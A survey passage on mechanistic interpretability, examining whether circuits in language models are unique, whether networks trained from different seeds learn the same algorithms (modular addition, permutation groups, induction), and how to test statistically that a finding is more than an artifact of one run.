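An exhaustive search is still possible in a language model if the research question is narrow enough. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group of 12 MLP neurons. The prompts were two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a simpler question about who the main character is. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of random neurons never did.

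The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it. This was more common when the model's confidence was low, as measured by the *margin*, the gap between the logits of the two answers. Two such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the results, so this finding is exploratory.

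Arithmetic partly explains the pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, it takes nine neurons, so any two sets that work must overlap. Yavuz found that adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well. The separate subsets may therefore be parts of one distributed contribution rather than different mechanisms.

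Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the standard checks without explaining much. A smaller model chose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on the neurons for a roughly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

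### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, draw two general requirements from this problem. A circuit should be *consistent*, meaning that mostly the same units matter across examples of a task, and *specific*, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest EAP-IG scores, then defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the examples.

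| Units | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent but not task-specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. A method that selects the same general-purpose MLPs for every task will produce consistent circuits, but they will not show how the model does any one task. Circuits made of neurons were task-specific but inconsistent, which is not necessarily a failure, since two science questions may require different facts. SAE features, which Li and Subramani tested on one model, were as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

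The choice of method affected which circuit was found more than the choice of task did. Circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

### Searching for different circuits on purpose

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that differ as much as possible. They used the name-completion task, in which a model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their method learns which connections to keep and penalises keeping any that an earlier circuit used. They found two circuits that always ranked the right name above the wrong one with every other connection set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, a Jaccard index of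 4.1%.

Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 connections. They also ran the search 20 times without the penalty, each time from a different random starting point. Only 20 connections appeared in every circuit, but random circuits would almost certainly have shared none. Together the 20 circuits used 6,560 different connections, while random ones would have used about 15,000. The search clearly chose some connections more often than chance would, even though any two circuits could still look different.

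Chen and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that some circuits with little overlap must give nearly the same result. A model's output depends on a sum of many contributions, and different sets of numbers can have the same sum, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 do. With so many possible circuits, some that share few parts will have nearly equal sums. The proof does not show that the model uses each of these circuits as a separate mechanism.

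### Real redundancy or loose criteria

Some networks have spare mechanisms. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over the name-completion task when the main heads are removed. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in 2023 and called it the *hydra effect*. Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits they found differ from these backups because the circuits are already active during normal operation.

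Their own results make it unlikely that the two circuits work independently. Removing the first circuit leaves about 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below chance. If the second circuit worked independently, the model should still be able to do the task. Either the few shared connections are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with what remains of the second circuit. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, which partly explains the low accuracy.

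The criterion is also easy to satisfy, since the right name only has to be more probable than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of just three connections that meets it 86.7% of the time. The connections run from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of one attention head, and then to the output. None of them feeds the head's queries or keys, so the head must attend about equally to every token and can detect little more than which words occur and how often. Wang and colleagues had already found that this head lowers the probability of names it attends to. The wrong name occurs twice and the right one once, so lowering each name's probability in proportion to its frequency would usually give the right answer. The circuit probably passes by this shortcut, which tells us little about how the full model does the task.

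Circuits differed less when they had to meet a stricter criterion. Using another discovery method, Chen and colleagues found that the two least similar circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens.

Even a score based on all the probabilities can favour the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size from four discovery methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score agreed with the model's answers less often on new prompts. They attribute this partly to the test, which replaces signals from outside the circuit and so gives the remaining components unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases.

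Circuits can also look different because the extraction method adds different optional parts to the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the words were. In the largest model, even pairs of circuits for words of similar frequency had an average Jaccard index of just 0.39. But connections found only in the circuits for one frequency range improved performance on other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. Swapping internal activations between frequency ranges also suggested that the computation was the same.

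The connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy. Those found in most conditions recovered at least 99% in the four larger models. Requiring a connection to appear every time is therefore too strict. In a set of 20 runs like Chen and colleagues', a connection with a 90% chance of appearing in each run has only a 12% chance of appearing in all of them.

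These results depend on testing exactly the connections the method selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in Makou and colleagues' experiments. A circuit can then seem to work because of connections it doesn't include.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation can still be useful for prediction and control. Both points can be right, because describing the mechanism accurately is a different goal from predicting or controlling behaviour.

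Méloux and colleagues also note that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities. Those formulations predict the same result for every experiment, whereas rival circuits often predict different results when someone removes a component that only one of them contains. The comparison therefore supports accepting multiple circuits only where no available intervention can distinguish them.

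Another proposal is to prefer the smallest circuit. In the XOR networks, this still left more than one explanation, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents methods that can prove a circuit minimal in several senses, but a network can have more than one minimal circuit. The three-connection circuit also shows that the smallest circuit to pass a weak test may be a shortcut.

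Méloux and colleagues see more promise in stricter forms of *causal abstraction*, the theory behind interchange interventions. These would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving components out. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complex. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore informative only if we restrict the map, usually to a linear one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained language model was known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. Linearity is therefore a reasonable but unproven assumption, and different linear maps can still have the same IIA.

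Researchers could also stop reporting a single circuit. In their work on estimation, Méloux and colleagues recommend finding circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8. They would eventually like methods to return a probability distribution over circuits. However, a high index may only reflect how the method breaks ties. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found high overlap between the attention heads selected in two versions of a model, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

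Reporting the connections that most circuits share seems the most useful option at present, as long as researchers check that this shared core works by itself. Reporting the core allows claims that hold across the whole set of circuits. In Makou and colleagues' copying task, for example, some heads attend to the previous token and pass information to other heads, which find the earlier match and copy what followed it. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism appeared in every condition, compared with only 15% of all the connections found in the largest model.

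## Whether networks learn the same algorithm across seeds and sizes

Two networks can use the same algorithm, meaning the same steps to solve a problem, even if different neurons, heads and connections carry out those steps. Researchers have compared algorithms across runs most thoroughly on small mathematical tasks, where they can check every possible input. The solutions to these tasks fall into recognisable families, but researchers have disagreed about what those families are, even for networks trained in exactly the same way.

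### Adding numbers on a circle

The standard task is *modular addition*, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number $p$. With $p=7$, for example, 3 + 6 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer does this. The network gives each number $a$ a position on a circle,

$$E_a=(\cos\theta a,\ \sin\theta a),\qquad \theta=\frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

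where the *frequency* $k$ is the number of times we go round the circle while counting from 0 to $p$. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features, after the method of splitting a signal into waves.

With $p=7$ and $k=1$, each step is 51.4°. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. Their angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos\theta(a+b-c)$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

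One frequency is enough in principle, but the nearest wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With $p=59$, which many of these studies use, they score 0.994. Networks therefore use several frequencies and add up the scores. For $p=7$ there are only three different frequencies, because $k$ and $7-k$ give the same scores:

| Steps from the right answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
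|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

### The clock and the pizza

The network still has to get from two positions on a circle to the position of their sum. The method that Nanda and colleagues described, now known as the *clock*, uses the identity

$$\cos\theta(a+b)=\cos\theta a\cos\theta b-\sin\theta a\sin\theta b$$

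and a similar one for the sine. It requires multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. Attention can do this, because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the tokens.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second method that needs no such multiplication. The *pizza* algorithm averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle:

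$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\tfrac{\theta(a-b)}2\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\theta(a+b)}2,\ \sin\tfrac{\theta(a+b)}2\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. With $p=7$, the midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 51.4° and the midpoint for 3 + 6 is at 231.4°, on the opposite side. Doubling either angle gives 102.9°, the position of 2. ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle, because they can compute absolute values and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The final score is

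$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{\theta(a-b)}2\Big|\,\cos\theta(a+b-c).$$

The clock algorithm lacks the first factor, which weakens the pizza algorithm's output when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. For $k=1$, the factor is 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. For $k=2$, it is 0.90 for 3 + 6, so another frequency can compensate.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another that always paid equal attention to both numbers. In the equal-attention network, the right answer's score depended strongly on $a-b$, and slightly changing either number's vector had nearly the same effect on the output (99% similarity, against 33% in the ordinary network). When they kept only one circle in the equal-attention network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs. The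 clock formula explained 75%, which would look quite good without the pizza formula for comparison.

In experiments that varied the strength of attention from none to normal, networks with strong attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, and those with weak attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock, perhaps because extra width benefits the linear layers more than it benefits attention. Some networks appeared to be hybrids that used the clock for some frequencies and the pizza for others.

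These results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Among transformers that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers passed this filter. Zhong and colleagues found that some of the other networks had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves. Yet *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across seven studies of modular addition. The filter may explain part of this conflict. It requires the four main components of the embeddings to be almost perfect waves, so a network with slightly irregular circles would fail it.

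### What the seed decides

Within one training setup, theory now explains which parts of the solution vary by seed. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 512 hidden neurons and no attention, mostly with $p=23$. In every run, each neuron's incoming weights formed a single-frequency wave with some phase $\phi$ (how far the wave is shifted), and its outgoing weights formed a wave of the same frequency with phase $2\phi$.

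The doubled phase is what doubles the angle. If $s=\theta(a+b)/2$ and the neurons' phases $\phi_m$ are spread evenly, then

$$\sum_m \max\big(0,\cos(s+\phi_m)\big)\cos(\theta c+2\phi_m)$$

is approximately proportional to $\cos(2s-\theta c)$, which equals $\cos\theta(a+b-c)$. All the other terms cancel. The neurons' inputs also carry the factor $2\cos(\theta(a-b)/2)$, whose size passes through the ReLU, so the result is the pizza formula. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) had already treated this sum as numerical integration, in which each neuron supplies one sample of a wave. It notes that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling only by running the MLP on every input, without explaining how the MLP does it.

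At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of training, that these frequencies compete within the neuron, and that one comes to dominate if it starts out large and its incoming and outgoing phases are already close to the right relation. Each neuron therefore adopts a single frequency whatever the seed, and the seed determines which one. With 512 neurons, the network used all 11 possible frequencies, so the set of frequencies was also the same in every run.

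Networks that learn their own embeddings typically use only a few frequencies, and the seed has more influence in these networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks for $p=31$ that differed only in their starting weights. Their outputs, taken over all inputs and possible answers, had a correlation of just 0.45, and their hidden layers had a CKA of 0.57. Networks trained with different learning rules agreed about as well as those that differed only in starting weights.

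A correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a single algorithm, even though it looks low for networks that solve the same problem. Scores from different frequencies are uncorrelated, so if two networks weight their frequencies equally, their outputs correlate in proportion to the share of frequencies they have in common. Two networks that each picked seven of the 15 frequencies for $p=31$ at random would share 3.3 on average, for a correlation of 3.3/7, or 0.47. This is only a rough check, because real networks weight their frequencies unequally.

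### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are essentially the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. A neuron can detect a remainder if its frequency divides $p$. With $p=66$, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6.

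When $p$ is prime, this doesn't work exactly, but a neuron can still respond to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an *approximate coset*. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and the network combines several of them. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. For $p=59$, one frequency puts the right answer 0.006 ahead of every other. By their formula, five random frequencies are enough to raise that lead to at least 0.5 with a probability of at least 90%. For $p=5{,}900$, nine frequencies are enough for an even larger lead with the same probability.

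In experiments with one to four layers and many training settings, McCracken and colleagues could usually replace the first-layer neurons with pure waves without losing any accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically, as predicted. The theory fits less well for networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use all the frequencies, about $p/2$ of them. The researchers don't know why adding embeddings or depth reduces the number so sharply.

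That exception counts in the theory's favour in one respect, because it shows that the claim of a logarithmic count could have been false. The link to the Chinese remainder theorem is looser. With $p=66$, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact remainders, but they often learned only one of these along with others that don't, and the two kinds of neuron behaved alike. The shared template is then that several waves together single out the answer. The clock and the pizza both fit this template because they differ in how a network combines its two inputs, which the template doesn't specify.

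Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that trained clock and pizza networks hardly differ. If a network ran the clock algorithm, the inputs to its MLP neurons for one frequency should lie on a circle. They examined a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues and found that these inputs filled a disc, as in the pizza network. They then trained hundreds of networks and found that neurons tended to respond most strongly to nearly the same pairs of numbers whether the network used ordinary or equal attention.

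With equal attention, the disc is expected, because if the embeddings lie on circles and the network just adds them, the MLP's inputs must be linear mixtures of the two positions. Ordinary attention could have produced a different shape, so the disc in the clock network is evidence against the original account.

However, the paper's statistics don't support treating the two kinds of network as the same. The distance between the networks was 0.78 on the measure of whether both numbers affect the output symmetrically, which the appendix labels a very strong difference, but only 0.03 for their response patterns. The appendix also reports that in networks with ordinary attention, a few neurons respond directly to $a+b$, so attention does some of the multiplying. On this evidence, the networks share a first stage and differ in how much attention contributes afterwards, which fits the hybrids that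 Zhong and colleagues saw.

Other architectures may rely more on multiplication. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a model that generates images of the answers also learned sine and cosine waves. Products such as $\cos\theta a\,\sin\theta b$ already dominated the input to the nonlinearity in its feed-forward layer, as the clock algorithm would require.

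### Combining permutations

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. Another is $S_5$, the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in modular addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all groups. It uses *representations*, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every operation $a$ so that combining operations corresponds to multiplying matrices. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

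$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c=ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos\theta(a+b-c)$, so each frequency is a representation.

$S_5$ has several basic representations. The *sign* representation assigns 1 to a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. The *standard* representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its trace is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one. This trace is 4 for the right answer and 2 for an answer that is one swap away.

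In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, scores from the sign and standard representations explained 85% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the part of the MLP's activity that matched $\rho(ab)$ for the standard representation destroyed the network's performance. Across 50 seeds, sign and standard were learned most often, but some runs learned others, including two with 5 × 5 matrices. No run learned the representation with 6 × 6 matrices, and the number of representations learned varied between runs.

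Chughtai and colleagues tested seven groups and two architectures and concluded that the networks always used this algorithm, but that which representations they learned depended partly on chance. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. They suggested that researchers might eventually compile a "periodic table" of the features that networks can learn.

### Two readings of the same networks

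Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup for $S_5$ in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorted rearrangements into *cosets*, such as the set of all rearrangements that send the object in place 1 to place 5. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation.

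A neuron can test whether the combined rearrangement sends the object to place 5 using only addition and subtraction. The first rearrangement sends the object to some place $x$, so the second has to send $x$ to place 5. The neuron can give the five places the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. It takes the value of $x$ and subtracts the value of the place that the second rearrangement sends to place 5. The result is zero exactly when these are the same place, so a nonzero result rules out the coset.

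The outputs alone can't show which account is right, because both accounts rank the answers identically. Twenty-five of these cosets, one for each pairing of a starting place with a final place, are enough to identify every rearrangement. The number of them that contain both $ab$ and $c$ is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, which equals the trace of the standard representation plus one. Stander and colleagues show that similar relations hold for other subgroups, which explains why the earlier measurements found representations.

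Interventions can distinguish the accounts. A ReLU neuron detects only positive totals, so it misses half the cases in which the total isn't zero. If the coset account is right, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should lower the loss. It did, from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$ on average over 128 networks. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this. Reversing the signs of both inputs left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero, as the coset account also predicts.

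The choice between the two accounts also affects how much the runs seem to differ. Stander and colleagues found that neurons for one type of subgroup could concentrate on different representations in different runs. Chughtai and colleagues' method would count these as different circuits, but they behave identically in terms of cosets. Some of the variation across seeds may therefore come from comparing circuits by their representations rather than their cosets.

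The coset account isn't complete either. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested explanations by trying to turn each into a proof that a network reaches some minimum accuracy, without checking every input. The coset explanation produced only vacuous guarantees because it leaves too much of the weights unspecified. An explanation based on sets of vectors that a representation's matrices permute among themselves gave useful guarantees for most of the networks. This explanation draws on both earlier accounts. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on every group, but they tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations.

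### Circuits across training and model size

No one can list every input to a language model, so researchers usually find a circuit for one task and then interpret its parts. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for four simple tasks, including name completion and subject–verb agreement, over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same kinds of components appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Individual attention heads gained and lost roles as training continued, but the algorithm they carried out together stayed the same.

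Persistence during training is weaker evidence than recurrence from a new seed, because each checkpoint is trained from the weights of the one before. A network may keep an algorithm because it is the natural solution, or only because nothing in training pushes the weights away from it. In later studies, Makou and colleagues found a copying mechanism that recurred across model sizes, and Trott found previous-token heads that recurred across both sizes and seeds.

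Models that differ only in their seed produce different outputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between such models' predictions during training. The models started out with nearly uniform predictions, quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply. All but the smallest then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. Predictions agreed more for common words and function words than for rare words and content words. Any claim that two models run the same algorithm therefore has to allow for some differences in what they compute.

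Researchers have released several sets of models for studying seeds. MultiBERTs (2022) contains versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and PolyPythias (2025) adds nine seeds for several sizes of Pythia. But Bali and colleagues note that most work on multiple seeds has compared performance or probed for particular linguistic information, rather than comparing internal mechanisms. Michaelov and colleagues (2025) trained six seeds for each of three architectures, two of which are not transformers, and followed them through training.

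The best candidate for a recurring algorithm in language models is *induction*, the copying mechanism that Makou and colleagues studied. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text and the latest word is "the", induction predicts "cat".

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for this and other structure in four seeds of a small transformer with two layers of eight heads. They measured each head's *susceptibility* to a token, which shows whether small changes to the head's weights that improve the model overall also make that token more probable. This gave each token in its context 16 numbers, one per head, which they used to draw a two-dimensional map that placed tokens with similar numbers close together.

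Tokens that continue a repeated pattern separated from the others as the induction circuit formed, and the same kinds of token occupied similar regions of the map in all four seeds. Baker and colleagues had earlier used susceptibilities to identify the induction circuit's heads in each of these seeds. The resemblance between the maps is harder to assess, because Wang and colleagues judged it largely by eye. In the seed they describe in detail, a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation between tokens. This direction mainly separates tokens that the heads promote from tokens they suppress, and models could share this separation without sharing more specific mechanisms.

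Comparisons across seeds become rare as models grow. The largest models in PolyPythias have 410 million parameters, and Bali and colleagues compared heads from models with at most 124 million. Studies that include models with billions of parameters usually compare different sizes or families, with one training run of each. The agreement they find between models is encouraging, but when two models differ, it is unclear whether size, training data or the seed is responsible.

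### Features shared between different language models

If two models use the same algorithm, we might expect their SAE features to correspond. Lan and colleagues tested this in 2024 by pairing features from different language models according to how similarly they responded to the same text. The arrangement of the paired features was much more similar across the two models than it was with random pairings. *Towards Universality*, also from 2024, compared a transformer with Mamba, an architecture without attention. Most SAE features had a similar counterpart in the other model, and Mamba had an induction circuit analogous to the one in transformers.

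Both results concern the relations between features more than the features themselves. Many of an SAE's features disappear when it is retrained on the same model, so a feature with no counterpart in another model may reflect the SAE's seed. Later work has moved towards coarser comparisons. For instance, Armstrong and colleagues map a few chosen directions between models, which doesn't require a complete list of matching features.

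### When agreement comes from describing less

Across all these studies, agreement tends to rise as descriptions become more abstract. Neurons rarely match across language models, heads match better, and the steps of an algorithm can recur even when the heads performing them change. But a vaguer claim is also easier to satisfy. Suppose every network for $p=59$ uses five of the 29 possible frequencies, chosen at random, and we make a series of claims about a second run on the basis of the first:

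| Claim about the second run | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|
| It uses the same five frequencies | 0.0008% |
| It uses one particular frequency from the first run | 17% |
| It uses at least one of the first run's frequencies | 64% |
| It uses five frequencies | 100% |

Each row gives a different claim about the same networks. The last claim is still informative because a network could in principle solve the task without using any frequencies, for example by memorising every answer. An abstract description is a discovery to the extent that it rules out other solutions that would have worked.

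Averaged results can agree even when the circuits behind them differ. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits of SAE features in the language model Gemma-2-2B and averages the features' directions into steering vectors. When the researchers drew new examples for the same model, the circuits' connections had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, while the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The paper attributes this gap to averaging, which makes the vectors insensitive to the circuit's exact connections.

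The effect can be large. Suppose every feature's direction has a component of 0.3 along one common direction and is otherwise random. Two features then have a typical cosine similarity of 0.09, but the averages of two separate sets of 100 features have a similarity of about 0.91, even though the sets share no features. The stable vector is useful for steering, and the common direction may be real, but the vector's stability is not evidence that the circuits are the same.

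Reducing the number of units can have a similar effect. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 features on a model with about 7 billion parameters, using five seeds. On average, 93% of the features matched across seeds, compared with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for a very large SAE. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would hardly match, so chance doesn't explain this result. But 15 features can capture only the broadest distinctions in the activations. The result is evidence that those distinctions are stable, but it doesn't show whether any finer ones are.

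Discovery is clearest when an abstract description predicts something beyond what it was built to explain. The coset account predicted that a different nonlinearity would improve the networks, and the number of frequencies continued to grow logarithmically as $p$ increased. For language models, the claim that some head attends to the previous token is fairly weak by itself, because a model with many heads could easily contain one. Trott's finding that such heads appear at about the same point in training in models of every size is more specific. So is the claim that a later head depends on them to continue a repeated pattern, which researchers can test by removing the earlier heads.

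## How to test whether a finding is more than an artifact of one run

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a language model and finds a feature that is active on citations of court cases. Another SAE trained on the same model might lack this feature. Even if the second SAE had it, a language model trained from another seed might not have learned anything about citations. These possibilities need different tests, and both tests have to allow for matches that arise by chance.

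### Planning the test

The researcher has seven decisions to make, preferably before looking at any new runs:

1. State the claim. "SAEs trained on this model usually contain a citation feature" is about one network, while "models trained this way usually represent citations" is about many.
2. Name the changes that shouldn't matter. For two SAEs on one network, these are the order of the features and their positive scale. For two networks, they also include a rotation of the residual stream, so the researcher has to align the decoder vectors first or compare the features' activations on the same text.
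3. Choose what to repeat. The first claim requires new SAEs and the second requires new networks. A claim about a circuit in one network requires new analyses with other reasonable settings.
4. Choose a matching rule, such as the nearest neighbour with a cosine of at least 0.7.
5. Set a null baseline, which is the score that unrelated units would reach.
6. Choose the number of runs.
7. Decide how to check function as well as geometry, for example by comparing what happens when each matched feature is removed.

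In his study of circuits in GPT-2 small, Mahale fixed his decision rules before the main experiment. He also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome, so that he couldn't present either result as a surprise.

### How many runs are enough

If a feature has probability $p$ of returning in each new run, it returns in all of $n$ independent runs with probability $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

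$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}.$$

For eight successes out of eight, the bound is 0.69, so a perfect record is still compatible with a feature that is missing from almost a third of runs. A single success gives a bound of only 0.05. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the rate that the researcher wants to establish:

| To show a rate above | Runs needed with no misses | Runs needed with one miss |
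|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |

Few projects can train 59 networks, but five are enough to show that a feature returns more often than not. Even large studies leave some uncertainty about individual features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a 96-run study, counted a feature as stable if it returned in at least 91 of 95 runs, and 91 successes give a lower bound of about 0.91 on its return rate.

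These bounds apply to a feature chosen in advance. If 16,384 features each had a 50% chance of returning in any given run, about 64 of them would return in all eight runs, and a researcher who picked those 64 would greatly overestimate their stability. One remedy is to select features using some runs and measure how often they return in others.

### Pairs, prompts and tokens

The 45 pairs formed by ten runs are not independent measurements, because each run appears in nine of them. If one run goes badly, all nine of its pairs will have low scores. When a pair's score is the sum of a contribution from each run, treating the 45 scores as independent makes the standard error of their average about three times too small. A better method is to resample whole runs and recompute the average each time. Mahale had 7,561 circuits, which form more than 28 million pairs, and calculated uncertainty by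 resampling the analyses that produced the circuits instead of resampling the pairs.

Extra prompts can't replace extra runs either. Suppose the effect of ablating a head has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs and 50 between prompts. With $k$ runs and $n$ prompts per run, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{k}+\frac{50^2}{kn}}.$$

One run with 10,000 prompts gives a standard error of 10 points, while five runs with 100 prompts each give a standard error of 5 points. Testing one network on millions of tokens can measure it very precisely without showing how much a network from another run will differ.

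It therefore matters what a "seed" controls. In Mahale's study, the seed only selected the prompts. Fixing it barely reduced the disagreement between analyses, from 73.2% to 73.1%, but this doesn't show that circuits would hardly change if someone retrained GPT-2 small.

### What chance would produce

A similarity score means little without the score that chance would produce. For the best cosine between one vector and $N$ random vectors in $d$ dimensions, a rough formula is $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$. This gives 0.16 for 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions, slightly above the true average of 0.14. Chance matches are much closer in fewer dimensions:

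| Dimensions | Average best cosine among 16,384 random vectors |
|---|---|
| 768 | 0.14 |
| 128 | 0.34 |
| 32 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.95 |

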